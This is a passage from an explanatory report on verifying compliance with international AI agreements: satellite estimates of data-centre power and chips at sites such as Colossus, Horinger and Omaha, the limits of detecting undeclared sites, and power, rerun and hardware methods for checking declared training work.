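Forecasts add further error. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. Judging by later entries, each reached that level about four months late. A power estimate can be accurate even when its date is wrong, and a rule that applies from the day a cluster starts running needs both to be right.

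### Why do estimates for Colossus vary so much?

Published figures for the older Colossus site in Memphis vary more widely. According to the Federation of American Scientists, calculations with the Epoch AI method ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The figures do not all describe the same thing, so the spread does not necessarily mean the method performed poorly.

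The 300 MW figure is the power that the site was due to receive from the grid. Cleanview counted 12 gas turbines in satellite images, at roughly 16.5 MW each, and added their 198 MW to the grid supply for a total of about 500 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates 340 MW of IT power, which would be 476 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. The Cleanview and Epoch AI totals agree fairly well, although Cleanview's is based on the power supply and Epoch AI's mainly on chips that Musk had disclosed.

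Anthropic, which rents the whole site, has since roughly confirmed its size. It announced in May 2026 that it would get more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, close to the 230,000 GPUs Epoch AI had counted from earlier reports.

The date of an image matters too, because xAI rebuilt the cooling while the site was in use. By September 2025 it had removed some air-cooled chillers, but the new cooling towers were still under construction and a third substation did not appear to be connected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for that period from 340 to 268 MW and raised it again in November. By February 2026 all the chillers were disconnected or gone. Anyone who added the old chillers to the new towers would have counted the same computers twice.

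At Colossus, satellite imagery showed the relative sizes of the substations, but the figures in megawatts came from the local utility. The utility had published an annotated satellite picture that gave one substation a planned capacity of 150 MW (it actually supplied 142 MW). A third substation looked about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility had separately announced an additional 150 MW for xAI.

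### What permits add

In the United States, permits provide much information that an image can't. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at peak demand, so the generators' total capacity gives another estimate of facility power. Epoch AI warns that some sites, increasingly the largest ones, have much less backup than that.

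Permit applications for gas turbines can be even more useful, because they often include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. An image shows planned buildings only after somebody has started to clear the land. However, the plans in a permit may change, while an image of 121 chillers is evidence that the owner has installed them.

If analysts know the type and number of chips, they can calculate IT power from those instead of using the cooling formula. The researchers consider this method more reliable but harder to use, because the chip information usually has to come from the company. An inspector who distrusts the company could not rely on that information.

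### Horinger, where documents are scarce

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power for Epoch AI in November. They had high-resolution images, chip sales estimates, some company material and local government notices, but no detailed permit like the one that helped at Omaha.

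The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so the north zone probably does not house powerful AI chips. Excluding that zone left four buildings that appeared complete and had dense cooling, and the cooling model estimated their IT power at 286 MW.

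The images also contained better signs of activity than parked cars. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. The ghosts show that a fan is turning, but not how hard the computers are working. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. For the fourth, a local government announcement said the builders had filed for completion in September, and the researchers allowed three more months for installing servers.

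Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then estimates how full the buildings were by multiplying capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the district that contains the campus. This reduces 286 MW to about 216 MW, of which 170 MW was running in November. But a district-wide average is weak evidence of how full a particular building is. If the three running buildings were full, their IT power would be about 224 MW rather than 170 MW.

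There was also no document listing exactly which chips each building held. Assuming that Huawei installs its chips about four months after selling them, Cottier and Bye estimated 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. At Abilene, by contrast, the developer had stated the number of GPUs in each building.

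The researchers checked whether Huawei could have supplied that many chips. The campus would have used about 11 percent of the 910C chips sold by the end of March, which they consider plausible. This check can rule out an impossible total, but it can't confirm where the chips are.

Assuming the right brand of chip is especially important here. Horinger has about 48,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW, while Abilene has 124,000. If a Chinese site of the same size used smuggled Nvidia chips like those at Abilene, an analyst who assumed Huawei chips would underestimate its computing power by a factor of 2.6. Assuming Huawei chips is fairly safe at Huawei's own flagship, but would be much less safe at a site whose owner buys from any supplier with chips to sell.

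| Site | What images supplied | What documents supplied | What analysts assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha | Number and size of tower fans, building progress | Nominal flow of the cooling towers | Chip types, from Google's holdings |
| Abilene | Building progress, chillers, substations | 103 MW and 50,000 GPUs per building | Some start-up dates |
| Colossus 2 | Chillers, condensers, turbines | GPU numbers and "compute power" | That the stated power covers servers only |
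| Horinger | Cooling towers, moving fans, building progress | Server type, completion notice, 76 percent district occupancy | Chip types and dates, from Huawei's sales |

The report's main comparison holds despite this uncertainty. Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger, and it would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its range. An inspector could be fairly confident that Horinger has more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. But if Huawei declared 80,000, the same evidence would be of little use for checking whether the true figure was 100,000.

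Estimates for China as a whole are even less certain. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report that published figures for the country's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They blame the lack of public accounts, because the biggest tenant does not file an annual report with US regulators and several of the largest landlords have never been publicly listed. Their own tally, which covers all kinds of data centres, is more than 24 GW at over 1,000 facilities. Horinger was relatively easy to study because construction there had begun with an official ceremony.

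## Can satellites find a data centre that nobody has declared?

Cottier and Bye knew where Horinger was before they studied a picture of it, but an inspector looking for an undeclared data centre has no address. An analyst can confirm a known site by examining a few images and counting the cooling units, whereas anyone searching a whole country has to check every building that might be a data centre and be right about nearly all of them.

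China is hard to search because it covers about 9.6 million square kilometres. At $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price the Federation of American Scientists quotes for commercial images, one complete set would cost about $144 million and would miss any construction that began afterwards. The same images of Madison County in Mississippi, where Epoch AI's researchers looked for Amazon's buildings, would cost less than $30,000 because the county has only about 1,900 square kilometres. Free Sentinel-2 images cover all of China, but a building of 2,000 square metres, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, would fill only 20 of the country's 96 billion pixels. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay these prices, and nobody needs to study a desert as closely as an industrial district, but people or programs would still have to examine an enormous number of images.

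The Federation considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even the very large ones its guide covers (at least 50 to 100 MW), because the buildings may be too generic to recognise. Smaller data centres can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings and may lack the distinctive equipment. Searchers also have no complete list of known sites to check the images against. Some companies publish their locations, and websites such as Data Center Map gather others from permits and news reports, but these lists vary in accuracy and completeness.

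### Is Epoch AI's coverage a detection rate?

Epoch AI's catalogue is the best public record of where the largest AI data centres are. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate that in November 2025 the catalogue covered 15 percent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The catalogue then held 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of about 157 MW per site.

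Epoch AI gets the figure of 46 percent by dividing the computing power it attributes to the sites in its catalogue by its estimate of all the AI computing power in use. The figure is not the share of data centres found from satellite images, and Epoch AI found most of its sites in other ways. Its researchers follow company announcements, news, other databases and social media posts. Stargate Abilene was on a list of chip clusters they had compiled earlier, and the New York Times alerted them to Amazon's sites in Mississippi. They then use satellite images to pin down the location and study the equipment. If they can't find a site in the images, they search for documents, and a permit often gives them a more precise address.

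Researchers looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. This is much closer to what a treaty inspector would have to do than finding a known site, although a business park where Meta was already building is an unusually good place to look.

The other 54 percent doesn't measure what satellites miss, either, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and prioritises the biggest sites, with a lower size threshold outside the United States. Some of the missing computing power is therefore probably at easily found sites that nobody has catalogued. The rest may be at sites too obscure to make the news. Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

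The jump from 15 to 46 percent is also less informative than it looks, because it came partly from growth at sites Epoch AI already knew, such as Abilene and Colossus 2. If the world's AI computing power doubles about every nine months, it grew roughly 2.7-fold in those 13 months, so the computing power in the catalogue must have grown about eightfold. Epoch AI added many sites to the little more than a dozen it started with, but the known sites also grew much larger. The owners of the data centres that 404 Media's headline calls "hidden" had generally filed permits or issued press releases, and an owner breaking a treaty would do neither.

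To measure a detection rate, researchers would need images in which they already knew where every data centre was. They would then count how many a searcher found without that knowledge.

### A small test of automatic detection

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggested training software to find undeclared data centres in satellite images, an approach they borrowed from work on nuclear non-proliferation. They noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, routinely uses satellite images to evaluate states' reports and plan its visits.

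In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program of this kind, the *Data Center Classifier*, which sorts sites into data centres and everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

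The pattern is consistent with large sites being easier to see, but the test doesn't establish 10 MW as the dividing line. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we can't tell whether the classifier would recognise one of 8 MW. Four misses are also very few, since a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in the sample. If there were 20, a true miss rate as high as 14 percent would be compatible with the result at the 95 percent confidence level. With 100 sites, the limit would be 3 percent. The types of building in the sample also matter. Amazon does not hide its standard halls, but a classifier that depended on visible cooling could miss them because they have no obvious fans outside.

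Koopmanschap and Barten's most serious omission is a false alarm rate. A program that labelled nearly every large building a data centre could also detect all the large sites, but it would be useless to an inspector.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure for the smallest data centre satellites can detect, about 10 MW or 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on this single analysis. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a paper about searching electricity data for hidden chips, Parshall (2026) writes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW. He cites only Koopmanschap and Barten for this, so his paper adds no independent evidence. The true limit could also be lower, since Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities.

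The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious, writing in 2026 that automated detection "remains primarily conceptual at present". A working system would need a large collection of training images and a purpose-built model that could consistently tell data centres from other industrial sites. Clymer's test is consistent with this view, since it suggests only that a program can recognise large data centres in a small sample, and scanning a whole country would be much harder.

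Even SynMax's experienced analysts initially missed the land clearing for a 40 MW project near Glasgow that they were monitoring. The project was four times the size of Clymer's apparent limit, and somebody who did not know it existed would have found it even harder to notice.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Whether satellites can find a small data centre depends largely on whether its cooling equipment still stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the cooling changes with the size of the site, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide anything.

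A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws 100 MW or more. At Colossus 2, 121 air-cooled chillers served about 200 MW, so a 100 MW site with similar equipment would have around 60 chillers in rows, far more than almost any other building needs.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 MW of heat. It usually does this with a large water-cooled chiller plant or an array of tall cooling towers on the ground, which looks different from the small rooftop towers on some commercial buildings. Such equipment makes economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and it stands out next to the small building that the site needs. Koopmanschap and Barten judge such sites "mostly detectable".

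A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents produces about 1 MW of heat. Air-cooled chillers can remove that much, and they do not stand out. About 3 percent of commercial buildings in the United States, or some 177,000, use central chillers. These tend to be larger buildings, and together they have 19 percent of the country's commercial floor space.

A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents gives off about 100 kW of heat, which ordinary packaged air conditioning can remove. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings, or 2.5 million, have such units. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive feature on the outside of a data centre this small, so closer pictures from an aircraft would not help much.

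The last column of the table shows how long each site would need to perform 10^24 operations if its chips ran at their peak 16-bit speed. That number of operations is the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of chillers or towers | Yes | 3 hours |
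| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tower array or large chiller plant | Mostly | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Much harder | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | No | 4 months |

A data centre can therefore be too small for satellites to find but still well above the size needed to break the draft treaty's training limit. This range of sizes is narrower for rules with higher thresholds. A site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years at peak speed to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and by then its chips would be badly out of date.

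The power figures in the table assume H100s. A site with 10 MW of IT power would have about 51,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI forecasts for Google's fifth Omaha building in 2028. If satellites can reliably find only sites above a fixed number of megawatts, the amount of computing power that could go undetected will keep rising as efficiency improves.

### How many false alarms?

Undeclared data centres would be so rare that even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms when searching a whole country. The United States had 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Commercial buildings have gotten larger in the United States* (2020).

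Suppose that ten of those buildings are undeclared data centres, and that a classifier finds all ten but also flags 0.1 percent of the ordinary buildings by mistake. (Both numbers are hypothetical, since nobody knows how many such sites there would be or how often a classifier would be wrong.) The mistakes alone come to 5,900 buildings. An inspector who picked a flagged building at random would have a 1 in 591 chance of finding a real site. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

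| Ordinary buildings flagged by mistake | False alarms | Chance that a flagged building is a real site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 59,000 | 1 in 5,901 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,900 | 1 in 591 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 590 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 59 | 1 in 7 |

A small test cannot show which row applies. If a classifier made no mistakes on 100 ordinary buildings, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which would mean about 175,000 false alarms across the country. Developers would have to test it on many thousands of ordinary buildings, preferably in the country being searched, because substations and cooling equipment look different from place to place.

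Inspectors could shorten the list by skipping buildings too small to hold a cluster above the threshold. This has limited value, because 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and the average American commercial building has about 1,500. Inspectors could also concentrate on new construction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates using satellites to detect the construction of data centres and power infrastructure as highly feasible, and ready within a year. But a search limited to new buildings would miss a data centre in an old one.

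People could then check the buildings the program had flagged. At ten minutes each, 5,900 buildings would take one analyst about half a year, which is manageable. Most of the mistakes would probably be obvious, such as a supermarket or a school with a large chiller. Inspectors could also cross every declared data centre off the list.

The remaining buildings would be ones that really do look like AI data centres, such as ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 MW (a 70 percent interval). That estimate was probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese facilities. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Their average capacity of 75 MW is well above the size at which Clymer's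 classifier found everything, so a satellite search would probably find many of them.

Somebody usually has to visit such buildings to find out what they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that satellite and aerial images will be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Whether inspectors could visit enough of them depends mainly on whether the buildings are in their own country. The American workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, according to Parshall, so a government searching its own territory could inspect even 5,900 buildings. Foreign inspectors would need the host government's agreement for each visit, or a treaty that gave them a right of access. A rival state would be unlikely to open thousands of buildings because of results from a program that was wrong 590 times out of 591.

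Inspectors would have fewer false alarms to check after the first search. A classifier that mistakes a hospital for a data centre one year will probably do so again the next, but inspectors who have already visited the hospital can ignore the alarm unless the building has changed.

### Could a large site stay secret?

All of this assumes the owner makes no effort to hide the building. Researchers agree that an owner can make a data centre harder to find from above, but they disagree about how large a site could stay hidden.

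Epoch AI argues that gigawatt-scale data centres are very hard to keep secret. Their cooling equipment is large and has to be outdoors to release heat. Building them takes thousands of people from several organisations (Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025), and it is difficult to vet everyone. Epoch AI therefore calls the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, "somewhat inapt".

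The fact that nobody has publicly exposed a secret gigawatt site only weakly supports this argument. Epoch AI's catalogue consists of places that somebody had already reported, many of whose owners wanted the publicity, so a successfully hidden site would not be in it. The physical argument is stronger, because one gigawatt is a hundred times the power at which Clymer's classifier began to find every site in the sample, and the building has to release all of the resulting heat.

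Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that smaller, deliberately hidden data centres, with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Tracing chips to their owners gives only a loose limit on hidden capacity, since about a million chips may be unaccounted for. They have not tested any of this, and they list deliberate concealment among the questions that need more research.

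The two positions are compatible because they concern data centres of very different sizes. Colossus 2, with 946 MW of IT power, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 11 times the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range and over 100 times the bottom. Epoch AI's argument is also weaker for smaller sites, which need less cooling and fewer workers. Secrecy presumably becomes unrealistic somewhere between 100,000 and a million H100-equivalents, but no published test shows where.

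An owner would have to keep a data centre secret throughout construction and for as long as the chips ran, which would give analysts many chances to notice it. If each monthly image gave them an independent 20 percent chance, they would have a 93 percent chance of finding the site within a year. The real chance would be lower, because a finished building that looks like a warehouse in January will look like a warehouse in February. New images add most while something on the ground is changing, so a search that began after construction had ended would have missed the best opportunity.

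How much inspectors could conclude from an empty search therefore depends on the treaty's limit. If a treaty limited only gigawatt-scale data centres, finding nothing would be fairly good evidence that a country was complying. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap a cluster's speed at the equivalent of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, a range in which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites. Under those limits, an empty search would offer some reassurance that careless owners were complying, but not that a determined state was. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, it would provide almost no evidence of compliance.

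*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains how developers may also be able to spread training over many small sites. An inspector would then be looking for buildings with the same air conditioning as their neighbours. However, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

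## What can imagery not show about a known site, and what other evidence can?

Analysts who have found a data centre still have to guess what is happening inside. Epoch AI has five high-resolution images of Google's openly acknowledged data centre in Omaha, along with regulatory filings, and estimates its computing power at about 199,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch had to infer which four types of Google chip the buildings use, and it labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

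Images don't show what the chips are doing either. At peak 8-bit speed, the chips at Omaha could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about three days. If they spent those three days answering users' questions instead, the fans and substations would look the same. Images also don't show who is renting the chips. The public knows that Anthropic rents all of xAI's Colossus 1 because Anthropic announced it.

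It is harder still to establish whether a training run breaks a rule. An inspector would need to know the run's total compute, some of which may have come from other sites. Some rules also require a developer to test a model or obtain approval, and overhead imagery cannot show whether the developer did either.

Heim and Pilz's sceptical case from late 2024 rests mainly on these gaps, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary. The Federation replies that images still provide an independent check on construction and visible equipment, but it agrees that they are unsuited to "measuring compute or internal activities". The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how useful a broad estimate of capacity is.

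Whether an estimate from imagery is accurate enough depends on the rule being enforced. If a treaty requires owners to register large clusters, an estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 can still prove that a 100 MW site belongs on the register. If the treaty limits training runs, the same estimate gives only an upper limit on the training the site could have done. Heim and Pilz's criticism is much stronger against using images to enforce training limits than against using them to enforce registration.

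### Whose permission does other evidence need?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al.) describes ten ways to check compliance, grouped by whose cooperation they require. Five are national technical means, which a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects: remote sensing (including satellites), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, would require agreements about chip design.

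For a known site, the main options are these:

| Question | Evidence | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there, and of what type? | Customs and sales records | Cooperation from exporters and sellers |
| | A count by inspectors, then cameras | Access to the building |
| Who is using them? | Billing and bank records | Authority over the cloud company or bank |
| | Whistleblowers | A safe way for staff to report |
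| Are they training a model? | Power measurements | A trusted meter on the site |
| Was the declared work what really ran? | Network recordings and reruns | Access, and a secure place to rerun the work |
| | Reports from the chips | New or modified hardware |

Baker and colleagues organise much of the same material into six layers. One is security features inside AI chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, namely network taps and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

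Wasil and colleagues' division helps negotiators work out what to ask the other side for. Baker and colleagues are more concerned with redundancy. They want each layer, once fully built, to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that if one fails, inspectors can rely on the others.

The two groups also give satellites different weight. Wasil and colleagues discuss remote sensing first, while Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers. This is probably because Baker and colleagues focus on rules about models, data and code, which satellite images can't show.

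### Counting the chips

The simplest way to learn which chips a building holds is to go inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge that such inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure the declared chips stay there.

Inspectors could check a site's declaration by opening a random sample of its racks. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips in racks of 72, or about 1,390 racks. If one rack in ten differed from the declaration, opening 29 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that differed. If only one in a hundred differed, inspectors would have to open about 270 for the same chance. They would also need to choose the racks themselves and give the owner no time to prepare.

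Counting the chips corrects the weakest part of an estimate from images, the assumption about which chip the site uses, but it does not show how the owner has used them. Wasil and colleagues note that data centre inspections could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Cameras have the same limitation, because a rack looks the same whether it is training a model or running one.

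Customs records can give an approximate count of chips without a site visit. Analysts can compare the number of chips an exporting country has sent abroad with the number that declared sites need. A surge in imports far beyond that need would suggest that some chips had gone elsewhere.

Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks arms exports, as a precedent. Officials check some transactions before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. The programme has uncovered violations of export law, but its post-delivery checks require a visit to the buyer. Customs records alone usually show which country the chips entered but seldom which building they are in, and they omit chips made domestically.

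Supplier records are more specific because they name the customer. In the Megaspeed case, a comparison of deliveries with the chips on site showed that about 50,000 chips were unaccounted for.

### Who is using them?

Billing records are the obvious source for a regulator with authority over the cloud company. Banks can supply similar clues about customers and buyers. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one suspicious-transaction report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized over $100 million. A suspicious payment for chips would be harder to recognise, because companies legitimately spend enormous sums on them.

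Whistleblowers could also name a hidden tenant, and they may be the only source who can explain what a project is for. Wasil and colleagues include employees, contractors and local residents among the potential informants. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement.

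That programme works in a country whose courts can protect the informant and collect the fine. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors. They propose regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy, but inspectors would need the government's consent to hold them.

### Training or inference?

Power measurements can distinguish training from inference without revealing the model or its data. Most of the evidence is from 2026, and the best real measurements come from a single chip.

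For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 open models, or did one of 25 things unrelated to AI, including sitting idle. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other activity with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

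Training stood out mainly because power drops briefly when the chip updates the weights, probably because this step depends more on moving data in and out of memory than on arithmetic. Inference does not update the weights, so it does not produce this drop.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training, each disguised in one of four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It recognised training at least 99 percent of the time for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent of the time for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

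These are good results for five seconds of data. However, the largest model had only 21 billion weights, and nobody knows yet how well the method transfers to other chips. It also requires a probe at the chip and probably an on-site guard to protect the probe. A site with 100,000 chips would need many probes unless inspectors monitored only a sample of the chips.

Chips also report their own power draw and other readings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, who used these reports to detect training with an average accuracy of 98.2 percent. But the reports pass through software the operator controls, so inspectors who distrust the operator can't rely on them.

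A single meter on the cable supplying the whole building would be much more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because users' requests begin and end at different times.

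The training rhythm drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for hours. A test for one fixed frequency therefore soon loses the signal.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each and measure how strong each frequency is in each piece. A program then looks for the best path from piece to piece, using this score:

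Score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

A real training rhythm scores high because it is strong in every piece and its frequency changes slowly. Inference may be strong at very different frequencies from one piece to the next, so a path that follows it loses points for each jump.

The researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. The program detected every simulated training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96 percent at the largest drift tested. A standard fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of the runs when there was no drift, but only 23 percent when the drift was moderate.

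The meter has to be fast enough to detect the swing in power. If it averages power over τ seconds, a swing that repeats f times per second shrinks to |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)| of its original size. At one cycle per second, averaging over half a second leaves 64 percent of the swing, and averaging over a full second leaves none. Kimpson and colleagues recommend at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary electricity meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be too slow to detect it.

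A false alarm rate of 1 percent is also too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site running only inference would trigger about three false alarms daily. Combining a whole day's readings works better. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways an operator might try to hide training, and the most effective escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a day, the program still caught at least 87 percent of those runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If that rate applied daily at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, inspectors would have to investigate about one false alarm every ten days.

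As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so the simulation fills a gap. But it can't replace measurements at a working data centre, because Kimpson and colleagues chose the strength of the inference signal themselves and assumed that the building's electrical system passed the training rhythm to the meter unchanged. The program also detects any regular rhythm of the right speed, so other equipment that switches on and off about once a second could cause a false alarm.

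Power is a much poorer guide to how much computing took place. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the number of operations from a site's energy use, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy per operation varies too much for power alone to put more than a weak limit on that number.

### Did the declared work really run?

Even if the meter shows that a site is training a model and its owner has declared a permitted run, inspectors still have to check that the declaration matches the work the chips did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies chip-level measurements to this problem. Most proposals instead rely on rerunning some of the work.

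Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes an early version, in which chips log their activity for later analysis. In the versions Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. With the same starting weights, data and code, they should get the same result.

Inspectors can save compute by rerunning only a random sample of the record. If a share p of the record is false and they rerun n randomly chosen parts, their chance of finding at least one false part is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a developer has divided a run into 10,000 parts and 1 percent of them are false, rerunning 300 parts gives a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, using 3 percent of the original compute. If only one of the 10,000 parts is false, rerunning 300 gives a 3 percent chance of finding it.

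A rerun may also differ slightly from an honestly reported computation, for example because the chips added the same numbers in a different order. Baker and colleagues outline ways of controlling such differences during inference.

A rerun also checks only the work the owner has declared. Inspectors would have to combine it with the chip-hour bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart propose, or find a way to record everything the chips do. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips or servers, could provide that record. In a large training run, the chips must exchange results constantly, so the traffic reveals a great deal about the work.

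Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how this might work between rival states. The taps turn each recording into a cryptographic hash and give the inspectors only the hashes, while the owner keeps the recordings. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner has to put the matching recordings into an isolated computer system inside the data centre. That system checks the hashes, reruns the work and releases only an answer in a format both sides agreed in advance.

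Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can calculate the hashes on its own equipment and compare the results while guards and cameras watch for tampering. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 percent.

Such detailed records are needed because many possible rules concern more than the amount of compute. For example, an agreement might allow companies to run only models that have passed certain tests. Cankaya argues that neither total FLOP nor the split between training and inference would show whether a company was complying, but a sample of the actual work could.

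The design is a working draft that Cankaya published to attract criticism, and it has an unsolved problem with errors. A hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, or because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory. Inspectors couldn't excuse every mismatch, because the checks would then deter nobody, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every one as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn how often innocent errors occur, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

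Another option is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, a design called a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. One version has an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

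None of these technical checks is ready for use against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a state could probably get around both the features inside chips and the devices outside them.

### Finding small sites through the power grid

Power measurements may also help with the sites that are hardest to find by satellite. Parshall asks whether a country could use its electricity grid to search for clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. Each cluster would be legal on its own, but a developer could link many of them for a forbidden training run.

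Sixteen H100s and their servers typically draw about 16 kW. Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling, which brings the total to about 26 kW. An average American home uses 1.2 kW, so the cluster draws as much as about 20 homes. Parshall therefore rules out residential meters and concentrates on businesses.

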